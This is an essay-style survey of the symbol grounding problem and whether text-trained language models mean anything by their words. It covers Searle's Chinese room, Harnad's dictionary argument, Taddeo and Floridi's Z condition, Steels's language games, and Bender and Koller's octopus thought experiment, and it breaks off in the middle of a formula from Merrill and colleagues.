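# Symbol grounding in language models: circumvented by text statistics, or a genuine defect?

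## 1980 to 1990: the symbol grounding problem and what it asks of a language model

The symbol grounding problem, in philosophy of mind and artificial intelligence, is the problem of explaining how a system's symbols, such as the words a computer program stores and rearranges, can mean something to the system itself and not only to the people who read them. The printed word "dog" is about dogs only because English speakers use it that way. But a person's thought about a dog seems to be about the dog whether or not anyone else interprets it. Philosophers call this kind of meaning intrinsic.

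The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the problem its standard statement in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), building on an argument from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Both were writing about programs that followed explicit rules. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have revived the problem because they learn mostly from text and can write at length about dogs without any sensory experience of them. Researchers still disagree about whether that is a shortcoming and whether it is related to the false statements such models sometimes produce.

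### The Chinese room

Searle argued against a thesis he named strong AI, which holds that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. His example was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, a human reader will say no, although the story doesn't include that detail. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they stored an outline of what normally happens in restaurants.

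To test the claim that such a program understands the story, Searle imagined doing its job himself. He knows no Chinese. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English for choosing which characters to hand out in response to those that come in. He recognises the characters only by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions" and his replies "answers". Even if he gets so good at following the rules, and the rulebook's writers get so good at writing them, that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's, he still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it understands none either. The symbols have, in Searle's words, "only a syntax but no semantics".

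Two of the replies he collected matter for language models. Defenders of the systems reply accept that the man does not understand, but hold that the whole room does, including the rulebook and scratch paper. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would know only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". This answer is less decisive than it looks, because it assumes that the man would understand anything that a process running in his head understood, which defenders of the systems reply deny.

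The robot reply is to put the computer in a machine with a camera and limbs. Searle notes that anyone who argues this way concedes that shuffling symbols is not enough. He then argues that the camera would not help, because its signals would reach the man in the room as more Chinese characters, and the man would not know they came from a camera.

### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad accepted the conclusion about symbols and asked a narrower question, which was how the interpretation of a symbol system could belong to the system itself. He defined a symbol system as a set of arbitrary physical tokens that explicit rules combine and recombine by shape alone, and that someone can systematically interpret as being about something. Because interpretability is part of the definition, a program's output making sense to its users shows only that the program is a symbol system. Harnad calls the meaning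 of such output "parasitic" because, like the meaning of a book, it depends on the meanings in readers' heads.

Harnad illustrated the problem with two versions of a task that uses a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. In the first, you must learn Chinese as a second language from the dictionary alone. Each character you look up is defined by other characters, which you then have to look up too. This is very hard, but people who decipher ancient scripts manage something like it because they already have a language and know the world, so they can guess what an ancient culture was likely to write about. In the second, you must learn Chinese as a first language from the same dictionary. The entry for "zebra" gives you "horse" with "stripes", which doesn't help if you have never learned what any word stands for. Harnad thought this second task was impossible, and that a purely symbolic model of the mind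 was in the same position.

In a footnote to the same 1990 paper, Harnad extends his claim beyond dictionaries. He says the task would be just as impossible for a learner given the entire body of Chinese literature and everything else that symbols can encode, which is close to what a language model trains on. He gives no separate argument for this extension, and it is less obviously true than the claim about dictionaries, because literature records how people use words in millions of situations, which a dictionary mostly does not.

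The usual answer in 1990 was that symbols get their meaning when somebody connects the system to the world in the right way. Harnad replied that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of cognition, and sketched a solution that starts from the senses. An iconic representation is an internal copy of the pattern that an object casts on the sense organs, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. A system can lay one icon over another to tell whether two inputs differ and by how much. It cannot identify either input from icons alone, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. To do that, it needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from mules, giraffes and whatever else it might confuse with them. The system can then attach a name to the category.

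Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded in this way, "zebra" doesn't need its own direct link to perception. A person who has never seen a zebra, but knows that it is a horse with stripes, could recognise one at first sight. Harnad therefore claims only that some set of words must be linked directly to perception, and the rest can be grounded through definitions. He proposed using neural networks, which adjust themselves from examples, to learn the features that distinguish each category.

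Harnad disagreed with Searle about robots. He held that a machine with all of a person's sensory, bodily and verbal abilities would be grounded in the world, though he accepted that even this could not guarantee subjective meaning.

### How a language model handles words

Harnad listed it as a strength of neural networks that they escape the symbol grounding problem, as long as they are not meant to be symbol systems. Language models are neural networks, but this exemption does not obviously extend to them, because the networks in his proposal took in sensory patterns, while a model that learns from text takes in something much more like the characters in the dictionary.

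A language model takes in tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed list. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) explains that in one such list " the", with the space before it, is number 262. It also notes that "127" is a single token, while "677" is split into two. The splits depend on which strings of characters were common in the text that the list's makers used. The number 262 does not resemble the word it stands for, and in this respect tokens are as arbitrary as any symbol in Harnad's definition.

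The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that one can picture as a point in a space of very many dimensions. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe what follows. The vector starts out generic, and the network revises it layer by layer in the light of the surrounding text. The operation that does this, attention, computes for each token a weighted combination of information from the others. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the vector for "it" draw on the vector for "class". At the end the model gives a probability to every token that could come next:

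P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", most of the probability should go to "be". The model writes a text by picking a likely token, adding it to the sequence and repeating the process.

Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model processes text and code, often trillions of words, and predicts each next token. The training procedure compares each prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the network's weights to make that token more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to do this. Developers train the model further on sample conversations, on people's rankings of its answers, and often on tasks with results that a program can check. The quality of its answers now shapes the model, along with the text people have written.

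The usual explanation for how predicting text could teach a network about meaning is the distributional hypothesis, which says that words with similar meanings turn up in similar surroundings. The linguist Zellig Harris made it explicit in 1954. The lecture slides *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2022) give the example of "oculist" and "eye-doctor", which both tend to occur near words like "eye" and "examined". Giving the two words similar vectors helps a network predict the neighbours of both. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Distributional Semantics* treats language models as a generalisation of this idea, with grammar and reasoning added.

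The hypothesis has an obvious limit. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) points out that similar patterns of use can show that two words mean much the same, but not what they mean. Harnad's learner, counting characters, might work out that the Chinese words for "oculist" and "eye-doctor" are interchangeable and still have no idea that either has to do with eyes. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that vectors are less arbitrary than old-fashioned symbols, since text statistics shape them, but deny that this is enough to solve the problem. Vectors seem to lead only to more vectors, just as the symbols in the dictionary led only to more symbols, so the two philosophers call this the "vector grounding problem".

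The objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system came to do. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a model built to predict tokens does nothing else, and that its words therefore mean nothing. This argument also ignores post-training. Their example comes from grammar. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Experimenters have found information about grammatical number inside models, and when they erase it, the models get worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. So training on prediction alone can produce an internal state that carries specific information and that the model uses. But grammatical number is a feature of sentences, and the finding does not show whether any state inside a model carries information about dogs in the same way.

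### Five senses of grounding

The problem is difficult partly because researchers use "grounding" for several different relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five, and the word "dog" can illustrate all of them.

- Referential grounding connects "dog", or whatever internal state corresponds to it, with actual dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects "dog" with perceptions and actions stored in the same system: the look of a dog, the sound of barking, the movement of stroking its back. This is the kind that Harnad proposed.
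- Relational grounding connects "dog" with other words, such as "pet" and "furry". Text statistics supply links of this kind.
- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure that they mean the same thing by "dog", for instance when one asks whether the other's "dog" includes puppies.
- Epistemic grounding connects "dog" with a store of facts about dogs, as when a chatbot consults a database of breeds before it answers.

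Language models plainly have relational grounding. A search tool gives them epistemic grounding, and they can ask what a user means. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, none of this answers Harnad's question, because in each case one representation depends on another. The facts in the database consist of words, and what makes those words about dogs still has to be explained. Two speakers who agree on a use of "dog" must already have something in mind to agree on. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow a small exception for logical words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they license.

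More surprisingly, they apply the same reasoning to sensorimotor grounding. A stored image of a dog is one more representation, and we still need to explain what makes it an image of a dog. This is a little unfair to Harnad, who also said that inner pictures are causally connected to objects through a history of dealings with them. But then the causal history provides the grounding, and the inner picture is only one form that such a connection might take. That leaves room, at least in principle, for referential grounding in a system without eyes or hands. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved, but agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind.

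The question of whether a model's words mean anything "to the model" is still ambiguous. It can be a question about reference, such as whether some state of the model is about dogs regardless of whether anyone reads the output. It can also be Searle's question of whether anything in the system understands. Coelho Mollo and Millière make only the claim about reference in a blog post on the published version of their paper, and say that having states with content does not entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. A reader convinced by the Chinese room could accept their claim and still deny that anything in the system understands.

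### Lacking meaning and making errors

When a chatbot invents a court case or a refund policy, people often say that it lacks grounding. They may mean that its words lack meaning or that its statements are inaccurate, and either problem can occur without the other.

The man in the Chinese room gives answers as good as a native speaker's, but he means nothing by them. People can also mean something by a word and still apply it wrongly. Harnad borrows from the philosopher Saul Kripke the example of gold and fool's gold, a different mineral that looks like it. A prospector who calls a lump of fool's gold "gold" is mistaken only because he means gold by the word.

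Theories of representation allow for error. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, a state that could never be wrong would not be a representation. A false output is therefore poor evidence that a model's words are meaningless. If they were meaningless, "dogs lay eggs" would be false only on a reader's interpretation, and the model would not have got anything wrong about dogs. The usual term for chatbot failures, "hallucination", complicates matters because many researchers use it for output that the available evidence does not support, even if that output is true.

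A lack of grounding might still cause systems to make more mistakes, or stranger ones. Harnad suspected that it does. He described programs that answered questions about a scene sensibly but turned out not to "know" that a telephone is still there after someone hangs up and leaves the room. He took such errors as symptoms of ungrounded symbols, and expected programmers who fixed one to run into another. He was more careful in a different footnote, where he wrote that symbol grounding is, strictly, a problem for those who want to model the mind. If symbols alone could produce all the intelligent performance that engineers want, there would be no reason to demand that the symbols have intrinsic meaning, though he thought that grounding might improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

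The link to performance is therefore an empirical prediction, separate from the argument about meaning, and in its broad form it has held up poorly. Millière and Buckner report that leading models have matched or exceeded people on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. A lack of grounding may still explain particular kinds of error, but each kind needs its own evidence.

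### Three positions

Positions in the current dispute differ on both points. On the defect view, language models lack grounding, and this is a real deficiency however well they perform. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) states this view in Harnad's terms, arguing that statistical links among representations do not amount to representing what the symbols mean, and that the output has only the meaning that observers project onto it.

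Proponents of the circumvention view, including Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, agree that the models have no grounding of their own, but say they still get many of its benefits because people who had it wrote the training text.

The grounded view is that at least some words or internal states of language models refer to things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière defend it by arguing that text carries information about the world, and that training can select internal states because they carry that information.

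Floridi and colleagues argue that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem by relying on what other people have written. This works for a wide range of questions but fails on others, because a model has no independent access to the world to check its output against when the borrowed patterns mislead it. They therefore call hallucinations "intrinsic to this architecture". On their account, one can say that language models circumvent the problem and also have a genuine defect.

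## 1990 to 2019: robots, dictionaries and the rules for a solution

In his 1990 paper, Harnad did not say how many words a system would have to connect to the world directly, how anyone could tell that it had succeeded, or how much help it could take from people who already knew what the words meant. The last question proved the most divisive. It matters for language models because people who knew what the words meant wrote almost everything the models learn from.

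### Two tests, and two ways to learn a word

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether its side of a written conversation could pass for a person's. Harnad calls this test T2. His own test, T3, requires a robot that can converse as well as a person and do what a person can do with the things it talks about. It could discuss apples, pick them out from among pears and peel them, and its talk would fit its actions. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad classes language models as T2 systems and holds that grounding requires the abilities that T3 tests. He insists on action as well as perception because a system that only received images and named them would not have learned to do anything with what it saw.

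T3 is very demanding, since Harnad requires the whole range of human abilities, kept up for a lifetime. A system that fails it may still have grounded something. Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, says that "apples" is directly grounded for him if he can recognise and handle apples, and a modest robot might be able to do that for apples alone. Harnad would still want the robot to approach human scale before he believed that it meant what it said.

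Harnad distinguishes two ways of grounding a word. Direct grounding is learning a category by trial and error, with feedback on whether you got it right. Indirect grounding is learning it from a description. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014), which he co-wrote, illustrates the difference with a starving person who finds edible mushrooms and poisonous toadstools. Learning to tell them apart by eating them could be fatal. Being told that the toadstools are the grey ones with stripes is much safer, but it only helps a person who already knows what "grey" and "stripes" mean.

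Descriptions can also teach words for things nobody can sense. The same study gives the example of the "peekaboo-unicorn", a one-horned horse that vanishes without trace whenever anyone looks at it or points an instrument at it. Nobody could learn that word from examples, but the description is clear. Harnad adds that the words in a description must be grounded for the learner but need not be grounded for the source. People learn words from a printed dictionary even though it understands nothing, and he accepts that they can learn from a language model in the same way.

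### How many words need direct grounding

Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues asked how many words a learner must ground directly before they can learn the rest from definitions. They treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word to every word it helps define. They counted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and ignored word order and small words such as "not" and "with".

In their terms, a word is definable from a set U if every word in its definition is either in U or definable from U. U is a grounding set if every word in the dictionary is either in U or definable from it. A minimal grounding set is the smallest such set.

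Suppose a dictionary has only eight entries:

- big: not small
- small: not big
- animal: anything like a horse
- horse: a big animal
- line: a small stripe
- stripe: a big line
- zebra: a horse with stripes
- foal: a small horse

No definition uses "zebra" or "foal", so you can look them up last. The other six words form three pairs: "big" and "small", "animal" and "horse", "line" and "stripe". If you know neither "big" nor "small", each entry only sends you to the other, and the same is true of the other pairs. You therefore need to know at least one word from each pair, or at least three words in total.

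Three words are enough to learn the rest of this dictionary. If you know "big", "horse" and "stripe", you can look up "small" (not big), "animal" (anything like a horse) and "zebra", which needs only "horse" and "stripe". Once you know "small", you can also look up "line" and "foal". Any other choice of one word from each of the pairs big/small, horse/animal and stripe/line works too, so this dictionary has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 minimal grounding sets of three words each.

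Real dictionaries have far more circles of definitions, many of them long and overlapping, but the principle is the same: a grounding set must include at least one word from every circle. Let x(w) be 1 if word w is in the set and 0 if it is not. The task is then to

minimise Σ x(w) over all words w, such that Σ x(w) ≥ 1 over the words of every circle.

This is a standard problem in graph theory, and nobody knows a method that solves it quickly for every network. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues first shrank each dictionary by repeatedly removing words that are not used to define any other word, such as "zebra" and "foal". They call the remaining words the Kernel. They then searched for minimal sets with optimisation software, using only the first meaning of each word.

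| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cambridge International Dictionary of English | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman Dictionary of Contemporary English | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

Even after several days of computing, the figures for the two larger dictionaries are close to the minimum but may not have reached it. In every case the set is about 1.5 per cent of the words or a little less. The editors of the Cambridge and Longman dictionaries aimed to define everything with a basic vocabulary of 2,000 words, but in principle a quarter of that would have been enough.

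These numbers show how few words a learner has to learn by means other than definitions. The study assumes that those words must be learned through the senses, but the numbers don't show this, and its other evidence is mixed. If people ground these words by seeing and handling things, the words should tend to be concrete ones that children learn early. Kernel words are learned earlier on average than the rest of the dictionary, but they are also more common, and children may learn them early simply because they hear them often. The largest part of the Kernel, called the Core, supplied more than half of the words in the minimal sets in all four dictionaries, but its words were no more concrete on average than words outside the Kernel.

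Like Harnad's dictionary example, the study concerns only definitions. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues distinguish between being told what a word refers to and working it out from context. Their result does not measure how much a learner could infer from billions of ordinary sentences.

### Taddeo and Floridi's condition

The philosophers Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), set much stricter terms. They wanted to know how an artificial agent could develop meanings for its symbols from scratch, and argued that any explanation that starts with some meaning already in place begs the question. They called their requirement the zero semantical commitment condition, or Z condition for short. It forbids two kinds of help:

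- Innatism: nobody may install meanings in the agent beforehand.
- Externalism: nobody who already has meanings may supply them from outside.

The agent may have sensors, motors, memory and learning procedures, provided that none of these already carries meaning.

Taddeo and Floridi tested proposals against the condition and concluded that all eight failed. The first was Harnad's, which relies on a neural network to learn categories. If trainers correct the network with labelled examples, the categories come from the trainers. If the network learns without labels, its designers still have to build in some bias towards certain patterns and check whether the results make sense.

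Taddeo and Floridi made the same criticism of a simulation by Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad. The network had 49 input units that served as a simple retina and six for words. It learned to sort circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles, and then to name them. Finally, it learned words such as "symmetric" only from combinations with names it had already learned, as in "square is symmetric". The experimenters called this step "symbolic theft" because it spared the network the "sensorimotor toil" of learning from examples. This step is a small working example of indirect grounding, but people who already knew the shapes had trained the network, so in Taddeo and Floridi's view the simulation could not show where meaning originally comes from.

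Experiments with robots did not solve the problem either. In an experiment by Billard and Dautenhahn, one robot started with a complete vocabulary and taught it to eight others. At MIT, a trainer taught the robot head Kismet the word "green" by holding up a green object while saying the word, then hiding the object until Kismet asked for it. Taddeo and Floridi thought this was little different from loading a table of words and meanings into the machine. They added that Kismet had learned "green" only as a name for that one object, much as someone might call a black dog Blackie.

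Taddeo and Floridi's verdict against a robot that starts with the whole vocabulary is convincing, because such a robot cannot show how a vocabulary begins. Their rejection of a robot designed by Rosenstein and Cohen is less convincing. That robot recorded its distance from an object at regular intervals and grouped its movements by the shape of the resulting curve, so that chases looked different from escapes. Taddeo and Floridi rejected it because the programmer had supplied the axes of time and distance. It is hard to see what capacity that standard would permit, because every sensor records something in a format its designer chose.

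Taddeo and Floridi argued that such machines, even when successful, either miss the problem or "circumvent it, by implicitly presupposing its solution". Twenty years later, Floridi wrote that language models also circumvent it.

### A robot that names its own actions

Two years after the review, Taddeo and Floridi proposed their own solution, action-based semantics, in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007). Its basic idea is that an agent's first meanings are its own internal states, which its actions produce.

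Their example is a robot that moves around a laboratory and consists of two connected machines. The first drives the robot and detects light and dark. Each interaction e with the surroundings puts this machine into an internal state, S = f(e). The machine may be too coarse to register how far the robot has turned, so that left turns of 15 and 30 degrees produce the same state.

The second machine has no contact with the surroundings. It reads the first machine's states, even more coarsely, and assigns each new one a new arbitrary symbol. It stores the pair and reuses the symbol for any later state it cannot distinguish from the stored one. The symbol is therefore a function of a function, g(f(e)). If the second machine cannot tell left turns from right turns, one symbol covers both, and the robot has a general term for turning without being taught the category.

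Taddeo and Floridi suggest that a robot's second machine could learn to reuse its symbols reliably through Hebb's rule, by which connections that are often active together grow stronger. Simulated evolution would favour robots that learned in this way, because their environment would reward them with energy. Later generations would play guessing games, in which one robot uses its symbol and another must work out what prompted it. Robots that understood each other's warnings about predators would survive more often, so a shared vocabulary would spread. Taddeo and Floridi are proposing a design and how it might evolve, not reporting on robots that anyone built.

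The philosopher Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that no system can meet the Z condition, including Taddeo and Floridi's own robot. An agent that uses a symbol meaningfully can use it rightly or wrongly, so it must have goals at which it can succeed or fail. But Taddeo and Floridi had rejected earlier robots because someone else had decided what would count as success. If their own robot has goals, it fails for the same reason, and if it has none, it is like the sunflower they mention, which follows the sun without meaning anything by it.

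Their description of the robot supports Müller. They say that a symbol gets its meaning from whatever action produced the state, even if the robot acted at random or by mistake. When two states look the same to the second machine, the same symbol is correct for both by definition. It is therefore hard to see how the robot could misapply a symbol, at least before it starts talking to others. On the theories described in the previous section, a state that could never be wrong is not a representation.

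The appeal to evolution is also a problem. In 2005 Taddeo and Floridi rejected another proposal's use of simulated evolution as a source of meaning, because the programmer chooses which behaviour gets rewarded. In their own version, the rewards come from the robot's immediate surroundings instead of one overall score, but in a simulation someone still has to decide where the energy goes.

### Steels's language games

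A year after the action-based proposal, the roboticist Steels published *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (2008). He counts a symbol as grounded if the agent has a method, such as a pattern-recognition procedure, for deciding whether an object fits the concept associated with the symbol. By that definition, machines had grounded symbols since the early 1970s, when the robot Shakey could obey an instruction to go into the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner.

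Steels did not count Shakey as a solution, because its programmers had worked out by hand what "big" and "pyramid" should mean for a robot. He was also not satisfied with robots that learn from labelled examples, because people still choose the examples and supply the words and concepts of an existing human language, so "the semantics are still coming from us humans". He agreed with Taddeo and Floridi on this point.

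In *Language Games for Autonomous Robots*, Steels (2001) proposes letting robots make up a language among themselves. He describes a language game as a sequence of verbal exchanges between two agents in a particular setting. In the guessing game, each robot first sorts what it sees into its own categories. One robot then names an object, and the other guesses which object it means and learns whether the guess was right. After many rounds, the robots should come to share words that nobody gave them. Steels compares this to one person asking for the wine and another passing the vinegar. Both learn that the bottles can look alike, and both adjust. His main example is a game about colours, and he proposes testing his claim by checking whether the agents become more successful as they play.

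Taddeo and Floridi had already considered Vogt's version of such a guessing game in their 2005 review. They objected that it only lets robots share meanings they must already have, and compared it to giving Harnad's Chinese-Chinese dictionary to several learners instead of one. The comparison is unfair because the robots can see the objects they are trying to name, while the learners have only characters.

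Müller's objection is stronger. The programmers decided that the robots would play, what counted as winning and how a robot changed after a failure, so he asks for whom the result is a success. He compares the robots to a model of lactation, which produces no milk. The robots do show that machines can develop a shared vocabulary that nobody supplied. Whether the words mean anything to them depends on whether success in a game that somebody else set up can matter to them. The achievement is also narrow, because agreeing on names for colours falls far short of T3.

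Müller thinks researchers should separate two problems. The easy one is to explain and reproduce what meaning enables people to do. The hard one is to explain how physical processes give rise to meaning, which for him includes the experience of understanding. He recommends working on the easy problem, and by that measure Steels had made progress.

### Human text and the rule against outside help

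A language model breaks the rule against externalism more thoroughly than any robot in the 2005 review. Kismet's trainer supplied one word and a matching object, whereas a language model gets its entire vocabulary from human writers. It also fails Steels's requirement, because it takes its words and the distinctions between them from existing languages. Connecting a camera would not change this if the model learned from human captions how to interpret the images.

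But people also get most of their vocabulary from others. A child learns "green" much as Kismet did, from someone who already knows the word, and may well have an inborn disposition to learn language. On a strict reading, the child violates both parts of the Z condition, yet nobody concludes that the child means nothing by "green".

Taddeo and Floridi anticipated the comparison with human learners, for whom they say we can take for granted a natural predisposition to language, an existing language and a community that speaks it. They don't allow these assumptions for a machine. This restriction makes sense if the aim is to explain how meaning could arise where there was none, because an explanation that starts with fluent speakers assumes the meaning it is supposed to explain. It makes much less sense as a test of whether a particular system's words mean anything now. Taddeo and Floridi recognise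 this difference, writing that engineers may well be able to build an agent with grounded symbols, and that their question is how an agent could ground its symbols autonomously.

There is good reason to reject the Z condition as a test of whether a language model's words have meaning. A model that fails it does not reveal how meaning begins, but children's words have meaning even though no child reveals this either.

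Harnad's objection does not depend on the condition, so dropping it does not settle the matter in the model's favour. He accepts that people can learn from others, which is what indirect grounding is. An anonymous correspondent suggested to him that language models are grounded indirectly, through other people's experience, just as blind people know a great deal about colour from what sighted people tell them. Harnad replied that blind people can use what they hear because they have grounded enough other words in their own experience. The same was true of Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf from early childhood. On his view, grounding "cannot be indirect all the way down", and a language model has no directly grounded words to start from.

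The comparison with blind people therefore supports the correspondent less than it seems to, because it shows only that testimony can make up for a missing sense. Keller still had touch, taste, smell and the use of her hands, and her teacher spelled words into her palm while she felt the things they named. No human learner has ever had only testimony, so human cases cannot show whether testimony alone is enough.

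## 2020 to 2022: the argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however much text it is given. They supported this with a thought experiment about an octopus that taps an undersea cable and has no other source of information. They were objecting to colleagues who wrote that BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, "understood" or "comprehended" language.

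### Form, meaning and intent

By form, Bender and Koller mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. By meaning, they mean a relation between form and something outside language, which they write as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people use expressions to convey or accomplish. For example, someone who says "Open the window!" wants a window open. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it.

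Words also have a standing meaning, which stays the same from one use to the next. If a photographer asks you to "do a Napoleon", you start from what the name normally stands for and work out that you should put a hand inside your coat. Bender and Koller treat standing meaning as a separate relation, C. They hold that it too connects language to something outside language, since we must be able to check a sentence's truth against some model of the world.

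Their argument then runs as follows:

1. A language model trains only on form.
2. Meaning relates form to something outside language.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information to learn that relation.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller use the term "language model" only for systems that learn purely by predicting strings, so a language model in their sense trains only on form by definition. They exempt systems that train on anything more, such as reading tests with marked answers. Their claim that form carries too little information to teach meaning does not follow from these definitions and needs a separate defense. People often learn about things they cannot observe from the traces those things leave, as astronomers do when they infer an unseen planet from the wobble of its star. Bender and Koller accept that text is a trace of what people meant, and call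 it a "projection" of their intents. The dispute is about how much of what people meant one could recover from the text.

They also cite research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and babies learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart from short sessions with a Mandarin speaker but not from recordings. This evidence does not support their conclusion, because television shows things as well as naming them, so the children lacked interaction rather than a view of the world. How children learn also does not limit what a very different learner could do with far more text.

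### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate uninhabited islands. Earlier visitors left telegraphs connected by an underwater cable, and A and B use them to message each other. An extremely intelligent octopus, O, finds the cable and listens in. It knows no English and cannot visit or see the islands, but it is very good at statistics. Over time it learns to predict how B will answer A, and notices that some words appear in similar contexts. If someone showed it a coconut and a mango, it would not know which was which.

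One day O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. This works at first because A and B mostly chatted about their days, and coherent replies are enough for that kind of talk.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it could not build the catapult even if it had the materials. But B often said "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about ropes and nails, so O sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Bender and Koller argue that A supplies all the meaning herself, because people who write English sentences usually mean something by them and she assumes that this writer does too.

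Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon. O has no idea what she is asking for, and A would discover this if the bear didn't kill her first.

Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2. One continuation included the advice to "punch the bear, and then run faster to the store". They concluded that the model had learned which words go with "bear" and "stick" but not what the words meant.

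### Java without its outputs

The octopus has to reason and give useful advice as well as know what words mean. To isolate meaning, Bender and Koller turned to the programming language Java, where the meaning of a program can be stated exactly as the function from its inputs to its outputs. They imagined training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, and then asking it to run a program and give the output. The model would have seen only the code, never a compiler or what any program does with a sample input.

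"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) also gives an example in English. A model trains on English text and, separately, on a large collection of unlabelled photographs, with nothing to link the two. Someone then shows it a picture and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. The paper argues that the model could not be expected to answer, because its training never connected words to pictures.

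Bender and Koller admit that both tests are ridiculously unfair, but they argue that the unfairness comes from what the training data left out. Anyone who knows what Java means can run Java code, but the code alone does not include instructions for running it.

But real code does contain some clues, such as unit tests, which are short pieces of code that check whether a program gives the right answer for a particular input. Bender and Koller reply that a learner could use these only if its developers had built in the ability to recognise and interpret them, which would be a form of grounding. This reply is weak, because training a model to predict the number at the end of a test already pushes it to work out what the program does, without anyone needing to tell it that the line is a test.

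### The claim of principle and the prediction

Bender and Koller claim that the octopus does not know what words mean and that it will eventually be found out. They connect these claims by saying that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test".

This argument has done badly as a practical forecast. GPT-2 completed "Three plus five equals" with answers including seven, six and ten, and Bender and Koller argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. Leading models now do far harder mathematics, and Millière and Buckner report that they reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests. Current chatbots can also give advice on fending off a bear with sticks, which is an easier task. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues were more cautious than Bender and Koller. They accepted that the models of the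 time lapsed into the incoherence that led critics, including Bender, to call them "stochastic parrots", but thought it might be premature to conclude that later models would never understand language.

Bender and Koller had also considered whether enough text might let O keep up the pretence without learning meaning. They thought O would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies, because people constantly find new things to say. Their argument assumes that memorising is the only alternative to learning meaning. Language models do memorise some passages, but Millière and Buckner note that they can memorise only a limited amount and that they produce text that is not in their training data. The models are therefore not answering new questions by looking up stored replies.

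The success of today's chatbots does not refute the claim that text alone cannot, in principle, teach meaning. These chatbots are not language models in Bender and Koller's strict sense, because their post-training goes beyond predicting text. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, points out that a model can also write a function, run it, read the error message and revise the code, which the Java example rules out.

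Good performance may also be possible without meaning. Bender and Koller discuss systems that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any example translations. They write that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would show that accurate translation does not require understanding. Someone could make the same argument about the bear, that a system can give good advice about bears without knowing what "bear" means.

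That position is consistent, but it weakens Bender and Koller's case. They presented the failures of the octopus and GPT-2 as signs that something was missing. If success would not show that meaning is present, failure is weaker evidence that it is absent, and a critic can always call for a more sensitive test. The argument then depends almost entirely on the claim that form carries too little information.

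### What a learner can recover from assertions

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues tested that claim mathematically, starting with unit tests. A programmer who writes `x = 3` might follow it with `assert x == 3`, which checks that the two sides are equal. Programmers mostly write assertions they expect to pass, so the text of a program contains evidence about what its expressions evaluate to. Ordinary statements such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" provide similar evidence if people tend to tell the truth.

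The learner in their model gets more help than any real text would give it. It can choose any two expressions and any context, ask whether the expressions have the same value there, and always receive the correct answer. After a finite number of questions, it must give each expression e a representation, μ(e). A second procedure, δ, which cannot ask questions, then has to judge from two representations whether the expressions are equal in a given context κ. The learner succeeds in emulating the language if δ is right every time:

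e and e′ have the same value in κ if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) = 1

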